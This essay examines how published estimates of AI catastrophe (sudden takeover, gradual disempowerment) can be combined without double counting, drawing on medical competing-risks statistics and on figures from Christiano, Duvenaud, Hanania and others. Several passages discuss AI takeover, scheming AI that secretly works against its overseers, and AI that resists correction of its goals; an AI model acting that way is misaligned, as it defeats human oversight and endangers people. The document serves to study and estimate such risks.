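A takeover doesn't have to come early for this to work. A contributor to *superintelligence of the gaps*, a discussion on LessWrong, regards gradual disempowerment as the baseline for today's kind of AI. On this view, it continues until somebody finds a way for AI to learn deep skills quickly, which could happen at any moment and lead to an irreversible loss of control within months. If the breakthrough causes a takeover while people could still have recovered their influence, the future counts under T. If erosion has already become permanent, the future counts under G, and nothing the AIs do afterwards adds to the probability.

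### Competing causes of death

Medical statisticians deal with the same problem when patients could die of any of several causes. A man who dies of cancer can't later die of heart disease, however likely that was. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, call an event that rules out another in this way a competing risk.

Researchers usually follow patients over time with a Kaplan-Meier curve, which was designed for studies in which they lose track of some people, for instance because the study ends or a patient moves away. Those patients are dropped from the calculation from then on, which assumes that they have the same later risk as the patients who remain. That is reasonable for someone who has moved to another town. But researchers estimating the risk of death from heart disease often treat patients who die of cancer the same way, as if they had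 left the study alive and could still die of heart disease.

Austin and colleagues tested how much this matters on 16,237 patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure. Within five years, 5,970 had died of cardiovascular causes and 4,245 of other causes. They estimated the five-year risk of cardiovascular death at 43.0% with the Kaplan-Meier method and at 36.8% with the cumulative incidence function, which accounts for deaths from other causes. The lower figure is 5,970 divided by 16,237. The cumulative incidences for the two causes add up to exactly the share of patients who died of any cause, whereas separate Kaplan-Meier estimates add up to more.

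The discrepancy can be so large that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues (2012), in *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis*, studied 383 patients in Lille who had started a form of kidney dialysis that uses the lining of the abdomen. After five years, each patient would have died on the treatment, switched to another kind of dialysis, received a transplant or stayed on the treatment. Separate curves gave these outcomes probabilities of 50%, 59%, 39% and 12%, which total 160%. Allowing for competing risks gave 30%, 32%, 26% and 12%, which total 100%.

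The overstatement tends to grow as the competing event becomes more common. Sørensen and colleagues followed 156,245 Danes with a blood clot in a vein, of whom 48% died of non-cardiovascular causes during the study. Their estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was 30.7% with the naive method and 23.5% when the researchers allowed for the other deaths. In a comparison group from the general population, where 30% died of non-cardiovascular causes, the estimates were closer, at 23.2% and 20.2%.

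The higher figures are still useful as standalone risks. The medical counterpart is a Kaplan-Meier estimate for one cause. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* explains that this gives the risk "as if nothing else could happen before", and considers it justified to report such estimates alongside the others. In the running example, 19.5% may be a good estimate of how dangerous gradual erosion would be in a world safe from takeover, but it is a mistake to add it to a figure that assumes a different world.

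The figure can be wrong even as an estimate of the standalone risk if the patients who drop out differ from those who stay. Beuscart and colleagues simulated two dialysis centres whose patients would have lived equally long on dialysis, but only one centre offered transplants. The Kaplan-Meier method gave a higher estimate of the risk of death there, because healthier patients were more likely to get a transplant and leave the calculation. As the share of patients on the waiting list rose from 5% to 50%, the false gap between the centres' ten-year risks grew from 1.5 to 18 percentage points.

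The AI example has a similar complication, because most of the futures lost to takeover come from F, the branch with a fast, concentrated takeoff, where erosion is rarer. If each future lost to takeover would otherwise have been as prone to erosion as the rest of its branch, the standalone risk of erosion is about 18% instead of 19.5%. The overall risk is still 36%, because the erosion risk in the successive-route formula covers only futures without a takeover.

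### Mowshowitz's two phases

In a review of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that the dangers come in two successive phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI, which means getting it to do what its developers and users want, and also prevent catastrophic misuse. If they fail, they have lost, and if they succeed, they reach Phase 2, in which AI is better than people at practically everything, by an ever wider margin, and humans still have to stay in control. The alternative is to plan for a future they don't control and try to make it a good one, which Mowshowitz considers very hard.

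Mowshowitz thinks losing Phase 2 is the default, even if everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys them. He expects the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe to make people give up control one decision at a time. He calls facing gradual disempowerment the *good* scenario, because it means humanity has survived everything that could have gone wrong earlier.

Mowshowitz can therefore worry about both phases without contradicting himself. The overall risk is the probability of losing Phase 1, plus the probability of surviving it times the probability of then losing Phase 2. His review gives no numbers for these probabilities. If we use the running example's 20.5% takeover risk for Phase 1 and assume a 70% risk for Phase 2, the total is 0.205 + 0.795 × 0.7, or about 76%.

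The risk in Phase 2 also affects how much preventing a takeover reduces the overall risk. Halving the takeover risk in the running example, from 20.5% to 10.25%, cuts the overall risk by about 8 percentage points, since erosion ruins some of the futures in which a takeover was prevented. If the risk in Phase 2 is 70%, the same halving cuts the overall risk by only about 3 points.

One sympathetic reader of the review worried that people would take the phases too literally, as if Phase 2 began only after Phase 1 ended. Competition between countries, for example, already pushes developers to hurry and makes alignment harder. The formula can allow for this overlap because its two terms may share causes, as may the terms in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula.

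Mowshowitz also distinguishes the time when people die from the earlier point when humanity can no longer prevent it. He cites a forecast that puts an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and extinction 10 to 20 years away. These are two stages of one catastrophe, so adding their probabilities would count it twice.

The main dispute is over how likely people are to lose control after solving alignment. Some of Mowshowitz's readers think solving it would remove most of the danger. In their view, an AI that accepts correction and acts as an extension of its user would make people more capable instead of replacing them. It could also warn the leaders of the main AI companies and countries that they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that, with alignment solved, a future in which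 everyone loses power is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. Whether such a concentration of power is an existential catastrophe also depends on the definition, since some humans would still be in charge.

One of the paper's authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve the problem. He compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city, with human advocates who sincerely take their side. The advocates can't earn as much as people free to pursue their own interests, so their influence shrinks. Companies and governments keep bidding for the land until the monkeys have to sell and eventually can't pay rent. For him, the open question is whether problems that require everyone to cooperate get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and he said he wasn't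 certain.

So P(G|not T) depends on why there was no takeover. If AI stalled before it could replace people, there may be little risk of erosion. If many rival AI systems kept each other in check, the same rivalry could push people out of decision-making.

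## The objection that exclusive scenarios cannot add up to a high risk

When scenarios rule each other out, a high total can look like a trick. In its strongest form, the objection has four steps:

1. Only one scenario can come true. If AI systems seize power next year, people can't go on to lose their influence gradually over the following thirty.
2. The probabilities of such scenarios can't add up to more than 1. The more scenarios there are, the smaller each probability must be on average.
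3. Describing more scenarios therefore can't push the total towards certainty. It only cuts the same probability into smaller pieces.
4. So a high total must come from counting one risk twice, with sudden takeover and gradual erosion each getting the probability of the same catastrophe.

The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can add up to at most 1, but their total can still be high even if each one is small. Some sums do count the same risk twice, but they break the rules for adding probabilities in ways that are easy to identify.

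### The exchange under Hanania's essay

Readers debated this objection in the comments on Richard Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* (2023). Hanania, a political commentator, says that the case for AI doom fails if even one of the sceptics' arguments is right. If there are ten such arguments, each with a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

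One commenter objected that Hanania's method could also prove the opposite, because there are many ways AI could kill everyone, each has some probability, and only one has to happen. Another commenter defended Hanania, arguing that several arguments against doom can be right at once, so each new one lowers the risk further and the risk can approach zero. But the ways AI could kill everyone exclude one another, so the defender thought each must have a tiny probability and saw no reason for their total to approach 1 as the list grew.

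A third commenter replied with an example in which AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone in 2040 and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance in 2041, and so on for every later year. The total probability then approaches 1. These blog comments carry no special authority, but they illustrate the objection well, and Hanania's defender had a good answer to the example.

### Why exclusivity permits addition

Kolmogorov's additivity axiom lets us add the probabilities of events that can't happen together, so a contradiction between two scenarios is a reason to add their probabilities. Addition overstates the total risk when scenarios overlap, as in the earlier case where erosion makes a takeover possible.

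The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can add up to anything from 0 to 100%. Two such scenarios might have probabilities of 50% and 40%, or of 0.5% and 0.4%. One scenario could even have a probability of 90%, with the others sharing what is left. The total can also be high when every probability is small, since twenty scenarios at 4% each add up to 80%. Similarly, a person's death is certain even though a death certificate names only one underlying cause and most causes account for a small share of deaths.

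Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this point in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book tells one detailed story of extinction, and its online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, acknowledges that any particular path becomes very unlikely as details are added. It adds that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route, because many paths lead to the same place. The arithmetic works, since a thousand mutually exclusive stories at 0.09% each would add up to 90%. But there are also a great many detailed stories in which humanity survives, each very unlikely, so the argument that extinction is likely has to rest on reasons why most paths would end there.

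Describing another scenario raises the total only if the earlier scenarios did not already cover it. If someone divides the 0.205 for takeover into 0.12 for takeovers by a single system and 0.085 for takeovers by a group, the total stays the same. If they had considered only takeover and then realise that erosion could also be a catastrophe, their total rises from 0.205 to 0.36 because their first estimate was incomplete, not because the world has become more dangerous.

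The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests estimating the risk by adding up the probabilities of "destruction stories", each one conditional on the earlier ones not happening. Because the list may be incomplete, he treats the sum as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. The sum is a lower bound only if the listed probabilities are not too high.

### A risk that returns every year

In the example with a 50% risk each year, the scenarios are "AI kills everyone in 2040", "AI kills everyone in 2041" and so on. They exclude one another, and their probabilities are 50%, 25%, 12.5%, halving each year. After ten years, the total is 99.9%. So the total probability of exclusive scenarios can approach 100% as the list grows, contrary to the objection.

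Hanania's defender answered that this argument assumes its conclusion, because starting with a 50% risk every year already makes catastrophe nearly certain. Some endless series add up to less than 1. For example, 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 and so on comes to 2/3. There may be infinitely many ways for a stray brick to kill someone, but that doesn't make such a death likely.

The defender also made a better point, using the example of a gun that fires whenever a coin lands heads. If the coin is known to be fair, the person in front of the gun will almost certainly die after enough tosses. But if nobody knows whether the coin is fair, each toss the person survives is evidence that the coin favours tails, which lowers the chance of heads on the next toss.

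Suppose the yearly risk from AI is equally likely to be 0% or 50%. The table shows how a person's estimate of that risk changes as they update on survival.

| Year | Risk that year, if humanity has survived so far | Total risk by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 49.95% |

The total never passes 50%. After one year of survival, the probability of being in the dangerous world has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, so the risk in the second year is a third of 50%. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied the same effect in people's preference for earlier rewards. If a promised reward has a known, constant risk of being lost, its value should fall exponentially with the delay, but if the rate of loss is uncertain, the effective rate declines over time.

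But the total in this example is limited to 50% because the safe world has a weight of 0.5 and no risk, not because the scenarios are exclusive. Catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain in the dangerous world, so the weighted sum approaches 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the dangerous world had a weight of 0.9, the total would approach 90%. If the weights stayed at 0.5 but the safer world had a yearly risk of 1%, the total would reach about 82% after a century and keep rising.

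The point about survival matters for estimates over long periods. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, doubt that human oversight of very powerful AI could protect humanity for thousands of years, because every safeguard has some chance of failing and small risks accumulate. A known risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 95% over 3,000 years. But if 0.1% is the average of two equally likely rates, 0 and 0.2%, the total is about 50%.

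One reader of *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an essay about a similar problem in nuclear war forecasts, suspected that many long-range estimates are too high because forecasters may find it easier to judge the risk for one year and project it forwards as if they knew the rate.

Survival is weaker evidence of low risk if the risk changes over time. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to keep gaining abilities that older safety techniques can't handle. Ten years without a catastrophe from weak systems would then be little evidence about the risk from much stronger ones.

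### What the length of a list proves

Hanania's defender argued that adding arguments for safety drives the risk towards zero, while adding ways to die does not drive it towards 1. Neither claim is true in general, because the result depends on the probabilities and on how the arguments or scenarios are related.

Hanania lists eight arguments against doom, including that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, that alignment will be easy and that AI research will stagnate. He gives each a 10% to 35% chance of being right, using numbers he says he made up. Multiplying the chances that each is wrong gives a 12% risk that AI ends humanity. He suspects that more arguments would lower the figure, but admits that people can divide the arguments however they like and that some of his own overlap.

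Hanania's 89% comes from simple multiplication, which is correct only if the arguments are independent. With ten arguments at 20% each, the chance that at least one is right could be as low as 20%, if all ten are right or wrong together, or as high as 100%, if together they cover every possibility. An eleventh argument that restates one of the first ten does not raise the chance that at least one is right.

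Hanania's calculation also requires that one sound argument be enough to rule out the catastrophe. He is writing about misaligned AI that kills everyone, which easy alignment could prevent. But easy alignment would not rule out gradual erosion, which Kulveit and colleagues think could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Hanania's 12% is therefore not an estimate of the overall risk as defined here. He later reduces it to 4% by counting only cases in which people could do something about the danger. That figure may be useful for deciding what to work on, but the overall risk also includes unavoidable catastrophes.

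Cappelen and colleagues offer a more careful version of the same approach. They divide survival into four stories:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that does have destructive goals.

The method assigns each story a probability of success on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, so the stories don't have to be independent. The risk is the probability that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. The risk falls to 0.01% if each chance is 90% and rises to about 66% if each is 10%.

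Mixed opinions also give very different totals, even though all these calculations have four steps. For someone who trusts mainly in alignment, Cappelen and colleagues use success rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order of the list, and get a risk of 21.6%. For someone who trusts mainly in a ban, they use 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% and get about 48%.

If every survival story gets the same default probability, the number of stories listed affects the estimated risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts with four survival stories at 50% each and adds a fifth, "some other survival story", also at 50%. The risk falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the fifth turns out to contain four separate stories and each gets 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%, although nobody has learned anything about AI that justifies the drop.

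Examining the same list more closely can also raise the estimated risk. Grossi points out that people may oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half of the 50% chance that oversight succeeds depended on such methods. If alignment fails, that chance falls to 25%, and the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. This is one and a half times the original figure, even though the person started out equally unsure about every step.

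*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* explains that splitting an event into enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, but that people also forget to multiply the probabilities of the steps an argument depends on. The remedy for both mistakes is to estimate the probability of each stage given the earlier ones, and to accept a value near 0 or 1 where the evidence supports it.

### Soares's many ways to fail

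In 2022, Soares used a list to argue that the risk is very high. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference article, contrasts his approach with the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's "conjunctive" model requires six conditions to all hold for a catastrophe to occur, while in Soares's "disjunctive" model any one of several failures is enough.

Soares put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI within current lifetimes above 90%. He regarded ruin as the default because many things must go right together for humanity to survive. He argued that a leading developer must have enough time to make its AI safe, and that researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The developer's managers must also be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, probably under great pressure.

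These failures are not exclusive, because a developer could run out of time and also fall for a fake solution. Adding their probabilities would therefore count some futures more than once. The correct formula is:

P(ruin) = 1 − P(everything necessary goes right)

If three requirements each have a 50% chance of success, adding their chances of failure gives an impossible 150%. If the requirements are independent, the risk that at least one fails is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. If they all succeed or fail together, the risk is 50%.

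Soares accepts that the problems on his list are correlated, because a humanity competent enough to solve one would be more likely to solve the others. He therefore says that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He doubts that competence, partly because he thinks the American government handled Covid-19 badly. His high estimate depends much more on that judgement than on the number of problems. Someone who thinks governments and companies would respond well to a serious AI accident could accept his whole list and still put the risk far lower.

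One critic replied that AI doom is both conjunctive and disjunctive. For any one project to build human-level AI, the critic named four conditions for catastrophe and estimated each one given the earlier ones:

- The AI pursues goals in a way that could give it a reason to seize power (35%).
- Its developers fail to align it (25%).
- It gets access to resources in the outside world (75%).
- It is powerful enough to take over, perhaps with help from other AI systems (80%).

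For the first such project, multiplying the probabilities gives 5.25%. Much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% still give only about 45%. But humanity will probably build many such systems, and only one has to cause a catastrophe. The critic's total for all projects was about 25%, so roughly four fifths of the risk came from later projects.

That total also shows how exclusive scenarios can add up to a high risk. Only one project can be the first to cause an existential catastrophe, so "the first project causes one", "the second causes one after the first didn't" and so on are mutually exclusive. Each may have a small probability, but their sum can be several times larger. If the projects were independent and each had a 5.25% risk, six of them would give a total risk of nearly 28%. The critic expected many more than six projects, but also thought their outcomes would be closely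 linked and the risk per project would fall as developers gained experience.

The critic's more general point was that any event can be described as a disjunction or a conjunction. Rain tomorrow is both "rain in the morning or only later" and "clouds form and they release water". Neither description changes the chance of rain. A long list of necessary conditions doesn't show that an event is unlikely, because ten independent conditions at 99% each still leave a probability of about 90%.

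### Sums that do go wrong

The critics are right to reject some totals. The simplest mistake is to add the conditional risks without weighting them. In the running example, that means adding the 50% for F to the 30% for not-F and getting an overall risk of 80% instead of 36%. The 50% is a share of the 300 futures in F and the 30% is a share of the 700 in not-F, so they can't be added directly. The 80% is also higher than the risk in either branch, which is impossible for a weighted average.

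Without the weights, a longer list does inflate the calculated risk. If someone splits F into two equally dangerous versions, each still has a conditional risk of 0.5, so the unweighted sum rises from 0.8 to 1.3. In the correct sum, the two versions share F's weight of 0.3, so the total stays the same.

A less obvious mistake is to use weights that add up to more than 1. Someone might read a persuasive article about fast takeoff and give F a probability of 0.7, then read another about slow progress and give not-F 0.7 as well. The sum is then:

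0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.35 + 0.21 = 0.56

Because the weights are equal, one repair is to lower both to 0.5, which gives a total risk of 0.40. But the person should first ask which article was more convincing. The total is 0.44 if they keep 0.7 for F and lower not-F to 0.3, and 0.36 if they lower F to 0.3 and keep 0.7 for not-F.

The 56% total must be wrong, because neither branch has a risk above 50%. But incorrect weights can also produce a plausible total. Weights of 0.4 for F and 0.8 for not-F give 44%, which lies between the two branch risks even though the weights add up to 1.2. The only reliable check is to add up the weights.

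### Two camps and their favourite routes

The same mistake is much harder to see when the numbers come from different people. Suppose two camps agree on every conditional risk in the running example but disagree about takeoff. Camp A gives F a probability of 0.9, and camp B gives it 0.1. Camp A's probability of takeover is then 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.415, and camp B's probability of erosion is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.185. The table gives both camps' full estimates and two ways of combining them.

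| Estimate | Weight of F | Sudden takeover | Gradual erosion | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 0.9 | 0.415 | 0.065 | 0.48 |
| Camp B | 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.185 | 0.32 |
| A's takeover plus B's erosion | inconsistent | 0.415 | 0.185 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two camps | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.40 |

A journalist might ask camp A about takeover and camp B about erosion, since each has studied its own route most closely. Adding their answers gives 60%, which is higher than either camp's own total. It is also higher than the risk in either branch, so no weight for F could produce it.

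The usual check for double counting would miss this, because the definitions of the two routes don't overlap. The conflict is in the assumptions behind the figures. A gives a fast, concentrated takeoff a 90% chance, and B gives everything else a 90% chance, so the combined answer uses weights that add up to 1.8. Mixing the answers can also make the total too low. A's figure for erosion plus B's figure for takeover comes to only 20%, below both camps' totals.

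The journalist can still use both camps' expertise by asking for conditional risks. Camp A can say how likely a takeover would be if takeoff were fast and concentrated, and camp B can say how likely erosion would be if it weren't. The journalist also needs figures for erosion in F and takeover in not-F, and must then choose one weight for F and use it throughout. With a weight of 0.3, the total is 36%. If the journalist has no view about takeoff and trusts both camps equally, the total is 40%.

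## Published estimates taken apart

All the faulty sums so far use invented numbers. People who publish real estimates rarely show their weights, so a reader has to work out which scenarios the author added together, whether one future could fall under two of them, and which risks the author left out.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

Paul Christiano co-invented the training technique that made ChatGPT possible and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023), he guessed that the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die was 10–20%, and that the overall chance of doom soon after human-level AI was about 50%. Such a takeover is one form of doom, so the 50% already includes the 10–20%.

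After seeing people misinterpret his numbers, Christiano published a longer list the same year. It has three main figures:

- AI takes over: 22%.
- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete: 20%.
- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.

These come to 88%, but they overlap heavily. Christiano gives enough detail to divide the futures into separate groups:

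| Group of futures | Probability | In the 22%? | In the 20%? | In the 46%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, most humans die | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| Takeover, most humans survive | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |

The probability of takeover, mass death or both is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%. The 11% in the top row is subtracted because it is included in both the 22% for takeover and the 20% for mass death. If every takeover counts as damage, the remaining 15 points of the 46% must come from other causes. Christiano assigns them to other mistakes in a period of very fast technological change, such as people driving themselves crazy, setting up a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

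Christiano counts every takeover as damage, although he says that a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill anyone and that the resulting world might not be terrible. Someone who found half of the takeovers in the second row acceptable would subtract 5.5 points from the total.

Christiano's 22% is the sum of 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build and 7% for a case in which that AI doesn't take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover follows later. The second case is worded to exclude the first, so the two can't overlap. The 7% is a share of all futures. Among the 85% that escape the earlier takeover, the risk of the later one is about 8%.

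### Loose ends in the 46%

One reader put Christiano's figures into a spreadsheet with 100 rows, one for each percentage point, so that overlapping figures shared rows. The reader later noticed that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% for takeover has no deadline. Dividing 11 by 22 therefore doesn't show that half of all takeovers kill most people. If another 3% of futures had a takeover that killed most people after the ten years, the share would be 14/22, or 64%.

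The mismatch also affects the total, because the 46% has a ten-year limit but Christiano includes the whole 22% in it. When a reader asked about this, he replied that he expected almost all of the takeover risk to fall within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. If 2 of the 22 points came later, for example, the ten-year total would be 44%.

A different problem could cause real double counting, though probably not much. Christiano's 9% is for more than half of humanity dying without a takeover, but when he adds it to the total he calls it "additional extinction probability". He later admitted treating the two as nearly the same. But if a war killed 60% of humanity and AI then took over from the survivors, that future could count under both the 9% and the 22%. The overlap disappears if nearly all of the 9% is extinction, since extinction leaves nobody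 to take over from.

The groups don't match the division into sudden takeover and gradual erosion either. Christiano defines a takeover as a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people. The definition doesn't depend on speed, so some of the 22% could be erosion. Some of the 15% for other damage could be erosion too, but it could also be an unwise commitment that humans make and can't undo, without losing any influence to AI.

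He also does not consider the whole 46% to be risk "from AI". If people survive AI itself but die in a war fought with technology that AI helped invent, he would not say that AI killed them. One reader pointed out that this applies to most of the total, and the 9% and 15% do make up 24 of the 46 points.

Another reader objected that a future can be bad without being irreversible, so the other 54% may include bad futures too. For example, AI might keep an immortal dictator in power for a thousand years before things improve.

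Christiano warned that his numbers had only "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

### What Christiano says now

In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. He gave numbers that November:

- The chance of an AI takeover is "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to the introduction to his lectures by Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.
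- On the current path, there is a one in three chance of having superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.
- There is perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will make normal life impossible within a year, according to a Bulgarian news report, Dir.bg's *До година хората може да са мъртви или поробени от AI* (2026). This covers death, enslavement and collateral damage.

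Adding these three estimates would give more than 100%. The coin-flip estimate is a conditional risk, the one-in-three estimate is the probability of a capability and not of a catastrophe, and the 20% estimate includes disruption that people might recover from. Multiplying one third by one half gives about 17%, which is close to 20%, but the match may be a coincidence, because the coin-flip estimate has no one-year deadline and a takeover is not the only thing that could disrupt normal life.

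The 22% from 2023 isn't directly comparable with the coin flip, because it allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. When a reader asked Christiano in 2023 about a world that made no such effort, he put the chance that human-built AI would take over at 50%, compared with 15% in his main estimate. His figure for the careless path has therefore hardly changed, provided that "no effort" and "as fast and as easily as we can" mean roughly the same thing. He has changed his view of how soon the danger will come, and probably of how much to trust the response. Christiano and Wiblin describe the risk as exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

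The reader who asked had put the risk of catastrophe above 95% if governance was absent or mostly ineffective, while Christiano's figure was 50%. The reader then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever safety measures people tried would prove insufficient. That comes close to assuming the catastrophe, so much of the gap may come from the two answering different questions. Christiano still thought they disagreed about how hard a takeover would be to prevent.

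### Duvenaud's 70–80%

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a much higher total in August 2025. When Rob Wiblin asked him in an interview how he divided the probability of a bad outcome between acute and gradual disempowerment, he gave only a combined figure, a 70–80% chance that the world will have lost almost everything he values by 2100.

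Duvenaud's total of 70–80% covers more than gradual erosion, the subject of the paper, because it doesn't assume that anyone has solved alignment. He used to lead an alignment team at Anthropic and said he was still very worried about sudden loss of control. Adding Greenblatt's 40% for a misaligned takeover to Duvenaud's total would therefore count some of the same risk twice, giving an impossible 110–120%.

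His total is compatible with very different views of how dangerous erosion would be if people solved alignment and avoided a takeover. The middle of his range is 75%. If all of that risk comes from takeover or erosion, and takeover accounts for 10 percentage points, erosion must ruin about 72% of the remaining futures. That figure falls to about 58% if takeover accounts for 40 points, and to about 17% if it accounts for 70.

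A split would be difficult if events took the course Duvenaud considered most likely. He told Wiblin that he expected gradual disempowerment to continue for a while, perhaps until machines ran much of the military and people had lost touch with the state. He then expected a faster loss of power, such as a coup or an unfamiliar kind of cartel government. This is the overlapping case in which erosion makes a takeover possible, so any split would depend on how such futures were classified.

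Wiblin asked Duvenaud how much lower his estimate would be if he thought a lively future full of intelligent beings was good, even one he doesn't currently find beautiful. Duvenaud said it would fall to only 5–10%, to cover the risk that a stable ruling power would lock in mostly wrong values. At least 60 percentage points of his estimate therefore depend on his view that it would be a disaster for more competitive beings to replace humans. Those points can't all be assigned to erosion, because a sudden takeover might also lead to a thriving civilisation of machines.

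### A comment with 40% and 10%

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter put "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy at around 40%. The same commenter put scheming, in which AI systems secretly work against the people in charge of them, at 20%, and a direct takeover through scheming at about 10% after safety measures.

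The 10% is part of the 20%, because the commenter expects safety measures to stop about half of the schemers. Adding all three figures gives 70%, which counts the takeovers twice and includes scheming that does no lasting harm.

The commenter didn't add the 40% to the 10%, and it's unclear from the comment whether the two can be added. If no future is counted in both figures, the total is 50%. If every takeover is also counted in the 40%, for example because erosion makes takeover possible, the total is 40%. If the 40% is the standalone risk of erosion and the two risks are independent, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46%.

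Some overlap is likely. One of the paper's authors wrote in the same discussion that he was interested in gradual disempowerment largely because he thought it makes a takeover more likely. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, another discussion, notes that misaligned takeover and gradual disempowerment could both lead to concentrated power. The 40% therefore includes an outcome that either route could produce, while the 10% is for one route.

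The larger uncertainty is about what counts as a catastrophe. The comment replies to someone who thought AI was more likely to concentrate power in the hands of a few people than to disempower everyone. If half of the 40% consists of scenarios where a small group of humans rules, and an analyst doesn't count those as existential catastrophes, the two figures add up to at most 30%. That definition lowers the maximum by 20 points, twice as much as the largest possible correction for double counting.

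The same commenter did add two other figures, both taken from the person they were answering. That person had put scheming at about 20% and thought that, even without scheming, there was perhaps a 10% chance of AI systems lying egregiously despite some effort to prevent it. The commenter called this a risk of "30%-ish". If the 10% applies only to the 80% of cases without scheming, no case is counted twice and the total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%, close enough to 30% that the rounding is harmless.

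### Why Growiec and Prettner's two paths can't overlap

The formula from *The Economics of p(doom)* is easier to check. Its first term covers AI whose goals are misaligned from the start, and its second covers AI whose goals become misaligned later.

Growiec and Prettner pick several sets of values that roughly reproduce the published estimates of well-known people. They match one set, p1 = 0.7, p2 = 0.9, p3 = 0.4 and p4 = 0.6, to the 50% estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They stress that the four values are their own illustration, not Hinton's.

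In 700 of 1,000 hypothetical futures, AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people (p1). In 630 of those 700, it takes over the important decisions (p2), and in 252 of those 630, its goals are misaligned from the start (p3). The first term of the formula is therefore 252 out of 1,000, or 0.252.

In the other 378 takeovers, the AI starts with good goals (1 − p3). In about 227 of these, something later goes wrong and the AI can't correct its goals (p4). The remaining 151 turn out well. The 227 bad outcomes give the second term, about 0.227, and adding the two terms gives a total of about 48%.

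If an AI starts with bad goals and also resists every attempt to correct them, that future counts only under the first term. Without the factor 1 − p3, it would count under both, and the total would rise to 0.252 + 0.378 = 63%. With the values that Growiec and Prettner match to the 70% estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, the same omission would give an impossible 122% instead of 73%.

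The two paths differ in when the AI's goals go wrong, not in whether the catastrophe is a sudden takeover or gradual erosion. Growiec and Prettner's examples of delayed failure include pollution whose dangers become apparent only over time and the psychological harm of living in an alien world without meaningful agency. The AI can take over by violent seizure or voluntary handover. Either path could therefore involve sudden takeover or gradual erosion.

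Growiec and Prettner know of no expert who has estimated the four probabilities, and nobody can tell from Hinton's 50% alone how likely he thinks a takeover is.

### Other breakdowns

Some estimates include others. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (Borel and Rothschild, 2024), Kokotajlo gave perhaps a 20% chance of AI killing everyone and something like a 70% chance of "some sort of catastrophe", possibly one that doesn't kill everyone. The 70% includes the 20%, so adding them would count extinction twice. He didn't say whether the catastrophe had to be permanent, so the 70% may also include disasters from which humanity recovers.

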